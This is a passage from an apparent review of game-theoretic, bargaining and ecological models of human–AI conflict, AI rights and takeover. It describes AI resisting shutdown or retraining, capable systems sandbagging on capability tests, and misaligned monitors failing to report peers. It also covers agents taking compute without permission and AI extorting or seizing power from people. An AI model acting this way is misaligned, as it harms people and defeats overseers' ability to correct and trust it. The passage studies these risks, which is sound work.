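Salib and Goldstein propose avoiding this problem with smaller agreements that courts can enforce. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI can foresee this. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but everyone bears the risk that it fights back.

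In their game, "attack" means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting down or retraining the AI. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The table lists the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can.

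A right not to be deleted might help prevent conflict, but only in some cases. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right leads humans to exploit the AI instead of destroying it, with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep 3,000. The AI might also doubt that humans would respect a right that costs them money.

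Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other broke the agreement. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Attacking a peaceful partner is then no longer worthwhile, but if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best choice.

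There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but an advanced AI might be able to replace human workers with copies of itself, which none of these groups could do to each other.

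### How well the trade argument holds up

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future trades would generally only increase the number needed. But if each trade is worth 99.9% as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.999), even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Peace is better only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. If each trade were worth 300 before discounting, a discount factor above 0.94 would be enough.

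A longer horizon therefore favours peace in this model, whereas in Saklakov's model it favoured takeover. Saklakov's AI keeps earning after it takes over, while an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game brings a single payoff. A long horizon makes an AI more peaceful only if it would lose a substantial part of its income without people. Suppose a victorious AI could also earn 2 per round without humans. Trade would then catch up by only 1 per round, and peace would take more than 5,000 rounds to become the better choice. If the AI could earn 3 per round alone, trade would never catch up.

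The original prisoner's dilemma also depends on treating war or peace as a single choice. If being left alone were worth 3,000 every year and an attack still brought 5,000 once, two years of peace would be worth more than an attack, and peace could last without any new rights. If the winner instead collected 5,000 every year, attacking would still be the better choice.

Repeated trade prevents conflict only if neither side knows when the trading will end. In a final round, each side would prefer a payoff of 5,000 from attacking to 3 from trading. Expecting this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides could predict when the AI would become strong enough to attack safely, that date could act as the final round.

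The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. This could be roughly accurate if the AIs were copies with identical goals that could coordinate. If their goals differed, one AI might benefit from an attack that left the others without trading partners. A company that cheated its AI could also make other AIs less willing to trust people. But separate AIs would find it harder to organise a war. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if they fail to act together. A world of many AIs might therefore have more small conflicts but a lower risk of one large war.

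The argument is weakest for AIs that need nothing from humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AIs were better at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable tasks.

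An AI has reason to trade with people only if they don't use up the resource it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI limited by energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. An AI could also become so powerful that it faced no meaningful limits and had no reason to trade. Mohseni models what humans keep as an AI comes to need them less.

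Property rights could shift power toward AIs, because an AI could spend its earnings on computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. They would also make an AI's other rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. In their model, rights at worst delay a war that would otherwise start almost immediately, although Salib and Goldstein accept that a later war could be more destructive. This is reassuring only if war is nearly certain without rights. If monitoring and restricted access could have prevented war, giving the AI wealth could create a new danger.

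### Whether freedom would make AI more peaceful

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs with more freedom would have less reason to fight. Barnett expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any is strong enough to take over the world. If people respond by shutting down or retraining every AI that reveals such goals, the others will have a reason to hide theirs and try to escape.

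Barnett's example is an AI with roughly human abilities that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it stole metal or money, people might deactivate it, and it would make no more paperclips. If it could legally own property, it could buy a factory instead. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs and not grant every right they asked for.

In a reply to Barnett, Steven Byrnes compared this to giving burglars money so that they no longer have to pick locks. He argued that an AI will look for ways to break any law it could gain by breaking. An AI that makes paperclips might do well by running a factory, but it might do even better by also secretly releasing a virus that killed its human competitors. Barnett answered that societies keep the peace among people with very different goals by making crime unprofitable. Byrnes objected that most people also want to follow their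 society's norms, and that laws might fail if few people had this motive. Both relied on analogies with human society, which can't settle whether AIs would care about norms for their own sake.

Byrnes also pointed out that a bargain can amount to extortion. An AI could demand money in return for not starting a pandemic, then come back with a larger demand. Paying might be better than suffering the pandemic, so Fearon's reasoning would favour a deal, but people would still be worse off than before the threat. Barnett replied that AIs would probably create enough wealth to leave humans better off than if AIs had never existed. This is possible but not guaranteed, since 15% of a larger economy is worth more than 60% of a smaller one only if the larger economy is more than four times as large.

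More latitude reduces the risk only if it raises what the AI gets from peace by more than it raises what the AI can expect from war. In the opening example, the AI could expect 0.3 from fighting. It would gain by fighting if strict controls left it with 0.1, but not if property rights raised its peaceful share to 0.35. If it then used its property to raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, it could expect 0.5 from fighting, which is more than 0.35, so it would again gain by fighting.

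Two other replies to Barnett proposed giving AIs something to gain from peace without giving them full freedom. Alex Mallen suggested paying AIs and promising them autonomy later, once people had verified that the AIs were trustworthy or had made the world better able to withstand untrustworthy ones. Buck Shlegeris, who works on preventing AIs from misusing their access, favoured paying AIs while monitoring them, much as a bank pays its tellers but guards against theft. Barnett objected that an AI would have little reason to value payment unless the law protected its right to keep and spend the money. It might also expect people to switch it off indefinitely if it admitted having different goals. The commitment problem here lies with humans, who would have to convince the AI that they would keep their promise even when breaking it would benefit them.

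## What humans keep as AI stops needing them

A peaceful deal with an AI could still be bad for people, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point). Mohseni therefore asks whether a deal would leave humans better off than they were before AI. Some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies expect that it would, because they think AI will keep needing people, obeying them or following their laws. Mohseni argues that such mutualism, in which both sides benefit, will not last once AI is far more capable than people, unless the AI also cares about them.

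### The parts of the model

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A larger share makes people better off, though each addition helps less than the one before. AI also makes resources more useful to people, for example by inventing better crops and medicines. In the examples below, human productivity is 4, so any share does as much for people as four times that share did before AI. They therefore need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything. That level of welfare is 0.63 on Mohseni's scale.

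The AI's capability is its output per unit of resources, and its independence is the fraction of that output it would still produce without human support. Mohseni's measure of alignment, called care here, runs from 0 for an AI that values only its own goal to 1 for an AI that values only human welfare.

The last two parts are the losses that each side can impose on the other if they fail to agree. The human loss is measured as a fraction of people's old welfare, and the AI's is lost output as a fraction of the most it could produce. Neither loss has to involve violence. For example, an AI that outbids people for land and energy leaves them worse off.

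### When exchange is enough

An AI that doesn't care about humans gives up resources only if it gets more in return. Suppose its independence is 0.6, meaning that it would produce 60% of its maximum output if it kept all the resources and let human work collapse. If it gave people 30% of the resources, it could use the other 70% at full productivity and produce 70% of its maximum output. Humans would also gain, because they need only 25% of the resources to match their old welfare.

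If the AI's independence were 0.8, it could produce 80% of its maximum alone but would keep only 75% if it traded with people and left them the quarter they need, so no division would benefit both sides. Exchange can keep humans above their old level only while independence is below 0.75, which is one minus the share they need. If sustaining human work and institutions took a larger share, such as 0.4, that share would set the limit instead, at 0.6.

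Capability does not affect this limit. An AI ten times as capable would produce ten times as much both with human help and without it, so the comparison would have the same result.

Below the limit, a good deal for humans is possible but not certain. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose 5% of resources keeps people working and a failed deal would halve their old welfare. They would receive about 9.5% of resources and half their old welfare, even if the AI depended on them completely. Mohseni counts patience and speed of action as sources of bargaining power, so a longer horizon for the AI could weaken the human position even if its independence stayed the same.

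Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters to see how often this matters. Independence was below the limit in 62% of them, but exchange alone left both sides better off in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Competition between AIs would help people because rival AIs would bid for human help until they were offering its full value. But that value falls to zero as AI independence reaches 1.

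People could also protect themselves by threatening to do damage. Suppose they could destroy 30 units of a fully independent AI's output. If the AI could produce at most 100 units, it would give up as much as 30% of resources to avoid the damage, which is more than the quarter people need. If it could produce 1,000, it would give up no more than 3%. In both cases the AI would do better without humans, so the relationship would not be mutualism, and the AI would have a reason to disarm them.

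### The case from comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to stay useful because of comparative advantage, which is also why it pays Salib and Goldstein's lawyer to hire an accountant. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that limited computing power could still leave well-paid work for people.

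Suppose an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same computing power could do engineering worth $2,000, the human doctor should see the patient. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing power.

Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument is weaker if people and AI compete for energy. Smith compares this with what happened to horses. Horses could still pull loads after the car arrived, but the land for their stables and the labour of looking after them had become more valuable for other uses. He thinks governments would probably stop AI from taking the energy that people need, and that the cost of building chip factories is likely to limit AI before energy does. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking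 too much land and energy.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Each worker's wage ends up at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of total income falls toward zero. Total wages are still at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that this reasoning fails if the group must compete with AI for land or energy. Even then, he expects the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources to rise, because people also own those resources.

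Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human work adds some value. To maintain people's old level of welfare, the share of output it adds must be larger than the share of resources they need. Suppose human help raises an AI's output from 95 to 100. The AI would give up at most 5% of resources for that help, which would leave people with 29% of their old welfare if they had no other income.

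Restrepo and Mohseni disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what people have without a deal. In Restrepo's model, workers who cut themselves off keep everything they need to live as before, whereas Mohseni allows the AI to take some of it. Property income could make up for low wages only if the AI respected human property. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of such a fall within 20 years at roughly one in three, but notes that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Those sources of income would also depend on the AI respecting human property.

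### Partners that stopped needing each other

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells, and most of their genes are now in the host's nucleus. Mohseni argues that weaker partners like these survive because the stronger one still needs them or controls their reproduction, as farmers control that of cattle. If people survived for the second reason, AI systems would control human reproduction.

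*Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in the guts of animals, has lost its mitochondria entirely. Many microbes that live with little oxygen no longer rely on mitochondria for energy but still need them to build iron-sulphur clusters, which many proteins need. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that *Monocercomonoides* has bacterial genes that let it build the clusters elsewhere in the cell. At the time, it was the only known case of complete loss. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* also appears to build the clusters elsewhere, but it has kept a reduced form of mitochondria, probably because it needs them to form protective cysts.

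Plants offer more examples. Most land plants trade carbon for minerals with fungi in their roots. According to *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* (2025), several plant groups have independently lost this ability, usually while gaining another source of nutrients.

A partnership can also decay within decades. Clover houses soil bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, but fertiliser can supply usable nitrogen too. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) took soil from plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years and from unfertilised plots beside them. They added bacteria from each soil to clover grown without fertiliser. The clover's main partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and genes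 associated with poor partners were more than 28 times as common in the root nodules of clover given bacteria from that soil. This clover grew less, and the two changes contributed about equally.

These cases support Mohseni's claim that partnerships can end when one side finds a substitute. But *Entamoeba* shows that replacing one service may not be enough to end a partnership, and most land plants still have their fungi. An AI that could run its own servers might still need people to make chips. The clover result suggests a risk that the model leaves out. People's skills could decline while AI did their work, leaving them with less to offer if it needed them again.

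### When care has to replace exchange

A fully independent AI loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to people, so it will keep them at their old level only if it cares about them or they can impose large enough losses on it. Suppose people can't impose any losses and the AI's capability is 10. Leaving people a quarter of resources reduces the AI's output by 2.5 units and gives people welfare of 0.63. If the weights the AI gives to human welfare and to its own output sum to 1, it prefers this to keeping everything only when the welfare weight times 0.63 is greater than the output weight times 2.5, which requires a welfare weight above 0.80.

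| Capability | Least care that makes mutualism possible | Care required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The second column applies to any method of bargaining. The values in the third column are higher because an AI with all the bargaining power picks the division it likes best, so it must care about people enough to choose one that gives them at least a quarter. The exact figures depend on the units used to compare the AI's output with human welfare, so the important result is that they rise toward 1.

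They rise because Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value of that unit to people at their old level. This describes an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, but not one that wants to run a single factory well. If the value of resources to the AI did not grow with its capability, the minimum would stay at 0.28.

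Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If human productivity rose from 4 to 400 while capability rose from 1 to 100, people would need only 0.25% of resources, and the minimum would again stay at 0.28. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that productivity can rise so far, since people will always need some land, food and energy. Even if people needed very little, an independent AI that didn't care about them would have no reason to provide it unless they could make the AI worse off for refusing.

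Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI took nothing from people, the end of mutualism would leave no one worse off. But an AI with insatiable goals would want the land and energy that people use.

Even an AI with limited goals may need to care about people somewhat, because people may value being able to correct it. The AI must care more about them to accept more effective oversight. Suppose people care equally about control and consumption, the AI's goal is fully met, and the AI has all the bargaining power. If human control would lead to a correction 20% of the time, the AI's care for people must be at least 0.29 for it to accept that control. If corrections would happen 80% of the time, the minimum is 0.62.

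### Halting development and hiding capability

People who expect to lose their leverage might stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's deal and allowing a more capable AI that will renegotiate it. This is a commitment problem like Fearon's, except that the weaker side halts development instead of starting a war.

Mohseni works through an example with 1,681 combinations of the AI's future independence and bargaining power. If the AI doesn't care about people, they halt its development in 65% of these combinations, even though some later deal would have been better for both sides. The share rises to 86% at a care level of 0.8, because a caring AI offers a better deal today, which gives people more to lose. It then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. A binding promise about how the gains will later be divided would prevent these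 wasteful halts at any level of care, but the future AI might outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while people can still halt development.

People need to know how capable an AI is to decide when to halt it. If they would halt any system they found to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to appear weaker. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide. Hiding then gains the AI 7 on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of hiding is less than 7. Mohseni proves that, if highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, including the aligned ones. A system caught hiding is therefore no more likely to be misaligned than any other highly capable system.

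That conclusion depends on the model defining an aligned AI as one that values human welfare and its own continuation but has no objection to deceiving people for their own good. An AI that strongly valued honesty would be less willing to hide and might not do it. Still, the result is a good reason not to base a decision to halt on capability tests alone.

### Keeping aligned systems in the majority

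Even if developers build an AI that cares enough about people, less caring versions could replace it. Mohseni assumes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A variant that leaves a quarter of its resources to people therefore grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless the second faces sanctions. A sanction is any loss imposed on a misaligned variant, such as a developer withdrawing the product or customers abandoning it.

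If monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants and take half of their resources, misaligned variants lose an average of 30% of their resources. Aligned variants give away only 25%, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the average loss falls to 20% and the misaligned variants take over.

Using AIs as monitors is also risky because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. Suppose the monitors come from the population they watch and would catch 60% of misaligned systems if every monitor were aligned. Misaligned variants still die out if they start as less than a sixth of the population, but they take over if they start above that level. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

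When several AIs share resources, those that give to people grow more slowly than those that don't. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the quarter they need or below, however generous the others are.

The growth rule is the weakest part of this argument. Today, companies decide which models to copy, and customers may prefer models that treat them well. Mohseni counts these choices as sanctions, but a preference for helpful products could also make aligned variants grow faster from the start.

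### Who holds the leverage

An AI may need human help without needing it from any particular group. If ten towns could each maintain its servers, the AI could threaten to move to another town and so push each one to accept no more than it would get without a deal. Mohseni concludes that dependence protects only suppliers who can't be undercut, such as a coalition that jointly controls an input.

In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls the computing and supply chains that an AI with a capability of 100 depends on. This elite remains better off than before, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, because Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority had the elite's bargaining power and potential losses,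 it would need no care at that level of independence. Governments that restrict access to chips could therefore preserve human leverage without protecting most people.

Laws might spread the benefits more widely. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the relationship reciprocal. Mohseni has two replies. If AI remains a tool, the outcome depends on whether the people who control it care about everyone else. If AI has goals of its own, the legal rights to trade that Salib and Goldstein propose will protect people only while the AI gains from trading with them or would lose more by breaking the law than by obeying it. Once people are too weak to enforce the law themselves, the outcome depends on the values of whatever AI enforces it.

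The second reply may be too pessimistic if there are many AIs with different goals. They might enforce property law for their own protection, and the penalties they could impose would grow with their capability. People could benefit even if no AI cared about them. But the AIs might agree to respect only one another's property.

### Whether independence will grow with capability

Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent, gain bargaining power and be able to do people more harm, while the harm people can do will shrink relative to its output. If its independence stayed low, exchange could keep working at any level of capability, provided that its bargaining power did not grow too much.

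AI could become independent of humans by learning to do all the work that people do, or through robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing. Progress in one area doesn't guarantee progress in the other, since a system that writes excellent software still needs someone to mine copper and repair substations. New kinds of human work might also keep appearing, so AI might always depend on people.

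People also have some choice over how independent an AI becomes. They decide whether it may own its servers, hold its own money or direct the factories that make its chips, and they could withhold these permissions even from a very capable system. Companies may be reluctant to do so, since they often buy AI to replace human labour. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are.

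## Ecological models of competition for resources

Two populations can harm each other without either intending to. When sheep and rabbits graze the same field, every rabbit leaves a little less grass for the sheep. Ecologists model this competition with equations that don't include goals, plans or bargains. Applied to humans and AI, the equations show how people could lose resources to a growing number of AI systems that had no reason to fight them.

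### The competition equations

The standard equations are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Here, H is the size of the human population and A is the number of AI systems running.

Human growth = r × H × (1 − (H + a × A) ÷ K)

AI growth = s × A × (1 − (A + b × H) ÷ L)

The letters r and s stand for how fast the human and AI populations would grow if resources were plentiful. K and L are carrying capacities, the largest human and AI populations that the available resources could support if the other did not exist. The competition coefficient a measures how much each AI system holds back human growth, compared with one more person. When a is 0.5, two AI systems use up as much of what people need as one person does. The coefficient b measures how much each person holds back AI growth, compared with one more AI system. A population grows when the term in the outer brackets is positive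 and shrinks when it is negative.

If both carrying capacities are 100 and both competition coefficients are 0.5, each population stops growing when its own size plus half the other's equals 100. The two populations therefore coexist at about 67 each, below the 100 that either would reach alone.

If the AI's effect on humans rises to 1.2, an AI population of 100 reduces the resources available to humans as much as 120 more humans would. Those resources can support only 100 humans, so even a small human population shrinks. The AI population can always recover, because 100 humans reduce its resources only as much as 50 more AI systems would. Humans die out, an outcome ecologists call competitive exclusion.

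Humans can also die out if each AI system's effect on them stays at 0.5 but the AI's carrying capacity grows to 250. An AI population of that size uses as much of the resources as 125 humans would, which is again more humans than the resources can support. Growth in the AI population can therefore displace people without any hostility. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI systems also evolve.

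The table keeps the human carrying capacity at 100 and the human effect on AI at 0.5.

| AI's carrying capacity | AI's effect on humans | Humans settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 33 | 133 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0 | 250 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0 | 100 |

The human population would shrink substantially before it disappeared. At a competitive effect of 0.5, it has already fallen by half when the AI's carrying capacity reaches 150, and exclusion begins at 200. Technology that supported more people would help. If the human carrying capacity rose to 150 while the AI's rose to 250, a human population of about 33 would survive.

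The growth rates do not affect these results. An AI population that copied itself ten times as fast would reach the same final size sooner. Growth rates can matter if each population limits the other more than it limits itself, for example if both coefficients are 1.2. Then whichever population gets far enough ahead excludes the other.

Nobody has measured carrying capacities or competition coefficients for AI, so these numbers only illustrate how the equations work. The equations also describe human birth rates poorly, since people in rich countries tend to have fewer children. It makes more sense to read H as the amount of human activity that available resources can support. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies ecological theory more practically, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

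### What autonomy would change

Giving AI systems more freedom to act could raise their carrying capacity, because they could buy computing time or electricity without approval. It could also increase their effect on humans if they took land or energy that people needed. At present, people largely set the AI's carrying capacity by deciding how many data centres to build. The equations do not include how far ahead AI systems plan, because in them neither population plans ahead.

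The equations assume that AI systems do not depend on humans at all, so the AI population can grow to its full carrying capacity even if the human population, H, is zero. But today's AI systems would soon stop running if nobody maintained the power stations.

A small change to the equations, making the AI's carrying capacity depend on the human population, can prevent human extinction. Suppose the AI's carrying capacity is 2.5 times the human population, so that it is 250 when there are 100 people. Humans then settle at 50 and AI at 100, whereas a fixed AI carrying capacity of 250 drives humans to extinction. When the capacity depends on humans, the AI population can't eliminate them because it shrinks as the human population shrinks.

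Between these extremes, the AI might keep part of its carrying capacity without people. If it kept 40%, humans would settle at about 33. They would die out only if it kept more than 80%, since exclusion begins at 200, which is 80% of 250. If the AI's full carrying capacity were 500, the limit would fall to 40%. In Mohseni's model of exchange, by contrast, greater capability doesn't change how independent an AI can be before it stops gaining from people. An AI that weighs its options may limit its own growth to keep useful partners, but in the competition equations a population grows until limited resources stop it.

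The competition equations also let even a tiny AI population grow whenever resources are available, but a population that had to sustain itself might need a minimum size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models misaligned agents that acquire computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. The population grows only if it adds agents faster than it loses them, for instance to shutdowns. Suppose a group loses a tenth of its agents each period. If a group of 10 adds an average of 0.05 agents per member and a group of 100 adds 0.15 by working together, the small group shrinks by 5% per period and the large one grows by 5%, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

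Safety tests on a few agents could therefore miss a danger that appears only in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measuring how their joint abilities change. They call their model a toy theory. They assume that computing power doesn't run short and that large and small groups lose the same fraction of their agents, although defenders might detect a large group more easily.

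### Deliberate attack

*Civil Wars* (Affili, Dipierro and colleagues, 2020) adds deliberate attacks to the competition equations. Its examples include human groups at war and a software company that spreads viruses to damage a rival's operating system, but none involves AI. In the equations below, X is the attacking population and Y is the defending one, each measured as a fraction of what their shared resources can support.

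Attacker growth = X × (1 − X − Y) − g × c × X

Defender growth = q × Y × (1 − X − Y) − g × X

Here g is the attackers' aggression, c is what they lose for each unit of damage they do, and q is the defenders' growth rate relative to the attackers'.

If both populations grow at the same rate, the attackers win only if they start larger than c times the defending population. Suppose an AI population attacks humans and loses half as much as it destroys, so c is 0.5. If humans start at 0.5, the AI population must start above 0.25 to win. It would win if it started at 0.3 and die out if it started at 0.2.

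The level of aggression affects how soon the conflict ends but not who wins. The winner depends on whether X − cY is positive or negative. An attack reduces X and cY by the same amount, g × c × X, so the difference stays the same. Ordinary growth can make the difference larger or smaller but can't change its sign.

Timing matters if the populations grow at different rates. Suppose both sides suffer equal losses in the fighting. The AI starts at 0.1, and humans start at 0.2 but grow half as fast. An immediate all-out attack by the AI would fail. If the AI waited until the two populations had used up all the spare resources, it would have grown to about 0.54 and humans to 0.46, and the same attack would succeed. If humans grew faster, the AI would do better to attack while there was still room for both to grow.

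As in Goldstein's argument about shifts in power, a longer horizon could make a growing AI more willing to wait, so it would be peaceful at first but more dangerous later. But only the attackers make decisions in this model, which leaves out how people might respond. If they saw a rival growing, they could restrict its access to electricity, strengthen their defences or offer it a deal.

### Contests of endurance

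Some contests end when one side gives up rather than when it loses a fight. In the war of attrition, a game that biologists use to study animal contests, two rivals hold out for the same resource, and the longer they wait, the more it harms them both. The first to withdraw loses the resource.

Suppose humans and an AI both want control of an electricity supply worth 10 to each, and each side loses 1 for every day of deadlock. In one equilibrium, each side has about a 10% chance of giving up on any given day, and the dispute lasts five days on average. Each side wins half the time, for an average gain of 5, but loses an average of 5 by waiting, so the deadlock cancels out the resource's full value even without violence. In other equilibria, one side gives up at once because it expects the other to hold out.

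Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, suggest that humans and AI could end up in contests like this. The two sides might develop customs for sharing the resource, or one might usually prevail, depending on how much each values the resource and how well it tolerates losses. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof use no equations and do not work out how autonomy would affect the result. Independence would probably help the AI, since a system that relied on people to repair its servers could not hold out against them for long.

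Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also built a simulation in which a human plays the war of attrition and two other games against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a health policy setting. Claude tended to cooperate in all three games. This is weak evidence about the real model, because the simulation represents each AI with a few numbers, including one for autonomy. They acknowledge that they could not measure autonomy directly from published research and based its value on assumptions. The simulation also penalizes escalation more heavily as an AI becomes more capable, so greater capability leads to more restraint.

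### A simulation of governed coexistence

Chakraborty tested the idea of mutualism under governance in a simulation with four variables: how well humans are doing, how far AI has developed, the strength and legitimacy of governance, and the burden of conflict. In the simulation, humans and AI benefit from each other, governance restrains conflict, and conflict grows when the relationship becomes one-sided.

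The coexistence index in the table is high when humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. The domination index measures AI's advantage over humans and governance. Recovery time is how long the system takes to return close to its earlier level of coexistence after a shock.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict burden | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
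| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

Moderate governance did not guarantee a good result. Chakraborty also ran the simulation with 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7% to a stable state with little benefit. Low or moderate initial AI development usually led to coexistence, even when governance started weak, but high initial development led to domination.

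These results follow largely from the assumptions. The simulation is designed so that governance reduces conflict, which is why conflict rises without it. The coexistence index also counts highly developed AI as a success, which helps explain why excessive governance scores so badly even though it prevents domination as well as moderate governance does. But this doesn't explain why excessive governance leads to more than three times as much conflict. Chakraborty describes the simulation's equations in words but doesn't print them or their parameter values, so readers can't tell which assumption causes this.

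Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, the system always settles into a single "coexistence equilibrium", and that stronger governance makes one of those conditions easier to meet. But the definition of this equilibrium requires only that the system has stopped changing, so humans could be doing badly in it. Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of the theory's internal consistency, not as measurements of real societies. They suggest that too much control might have drawbacks but can't show how much control real AI systems need.

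### Peaceful outcomes in nature

Many species live side by side without driving each other to extinction. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think that the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to find and that the wolves keep other predators away. Some species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish usually do. Others ignore each other, as people and most plankton do. An AI whose goals differed from people's might likewise trade with them, avoid them or ignore them.

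On this view, greater capability doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely. A technology that let people kill jellyfish in large numbers might also make it easier to keep them away from swimmers. Similarly, an AI that could seize people's power stations might also invent a better source of energy and leave the power stations alone.

Examples from nature make peace look more common than it would be between close competitors, because today's species are the ones that survived, and most pairs of species have never competed for much. Avoidance is a good way to deal with a threat, but it doesn't help if two populations need the same land. A species can also wipe out others without wishing them any harm, as people have done to many rainforest species by clearing the land they lived on.

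*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that invasive species may be a better comparison for AI than species that have long lived together. A predator and its prey occupy different niches, whereas developers design AI to do what people do. When an invasive species has large advantages over a native one, the native species usually declines and may disappear.

### Whether humans and AI can occupy different niches

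In the 1930s, the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with the same food, and one died out. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) points out that species that share only part of their food can have competition coefficients of 1 or below, and so may be able to coexist. According to an ecological rule, when several species depend on one scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it outcompetes the others. Two species that depend on two resources can coexist only if each can survive on less of one resource than the other species can.

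Humans and AI partly meet this condition. People need food and clean water, and they lived without electricity for most of history. AI systems need electricity and chips but not food. However, farms and solar panels both need land and sunlight, and data centres draw power from the same grids as homes. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) suggests that people and an AI concerned with its own survival might also compete for economic opportunities and decision-making authority. People can often change jobs if AI takes over their work, but they have no substitute for the food that farmland produces.

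*The Limits to AIs*, a speculative essay Bardi wrote with Claude, considers competition for land. If AI systems covered the Earth in solar panels, people would have nowhere to grow food. Bardi hopes for something like a treeline, the height on a mountain above which trees can't grow, so grass there doesn't compete with them for light. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. By Bardi's estimate, 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but suitable for people.

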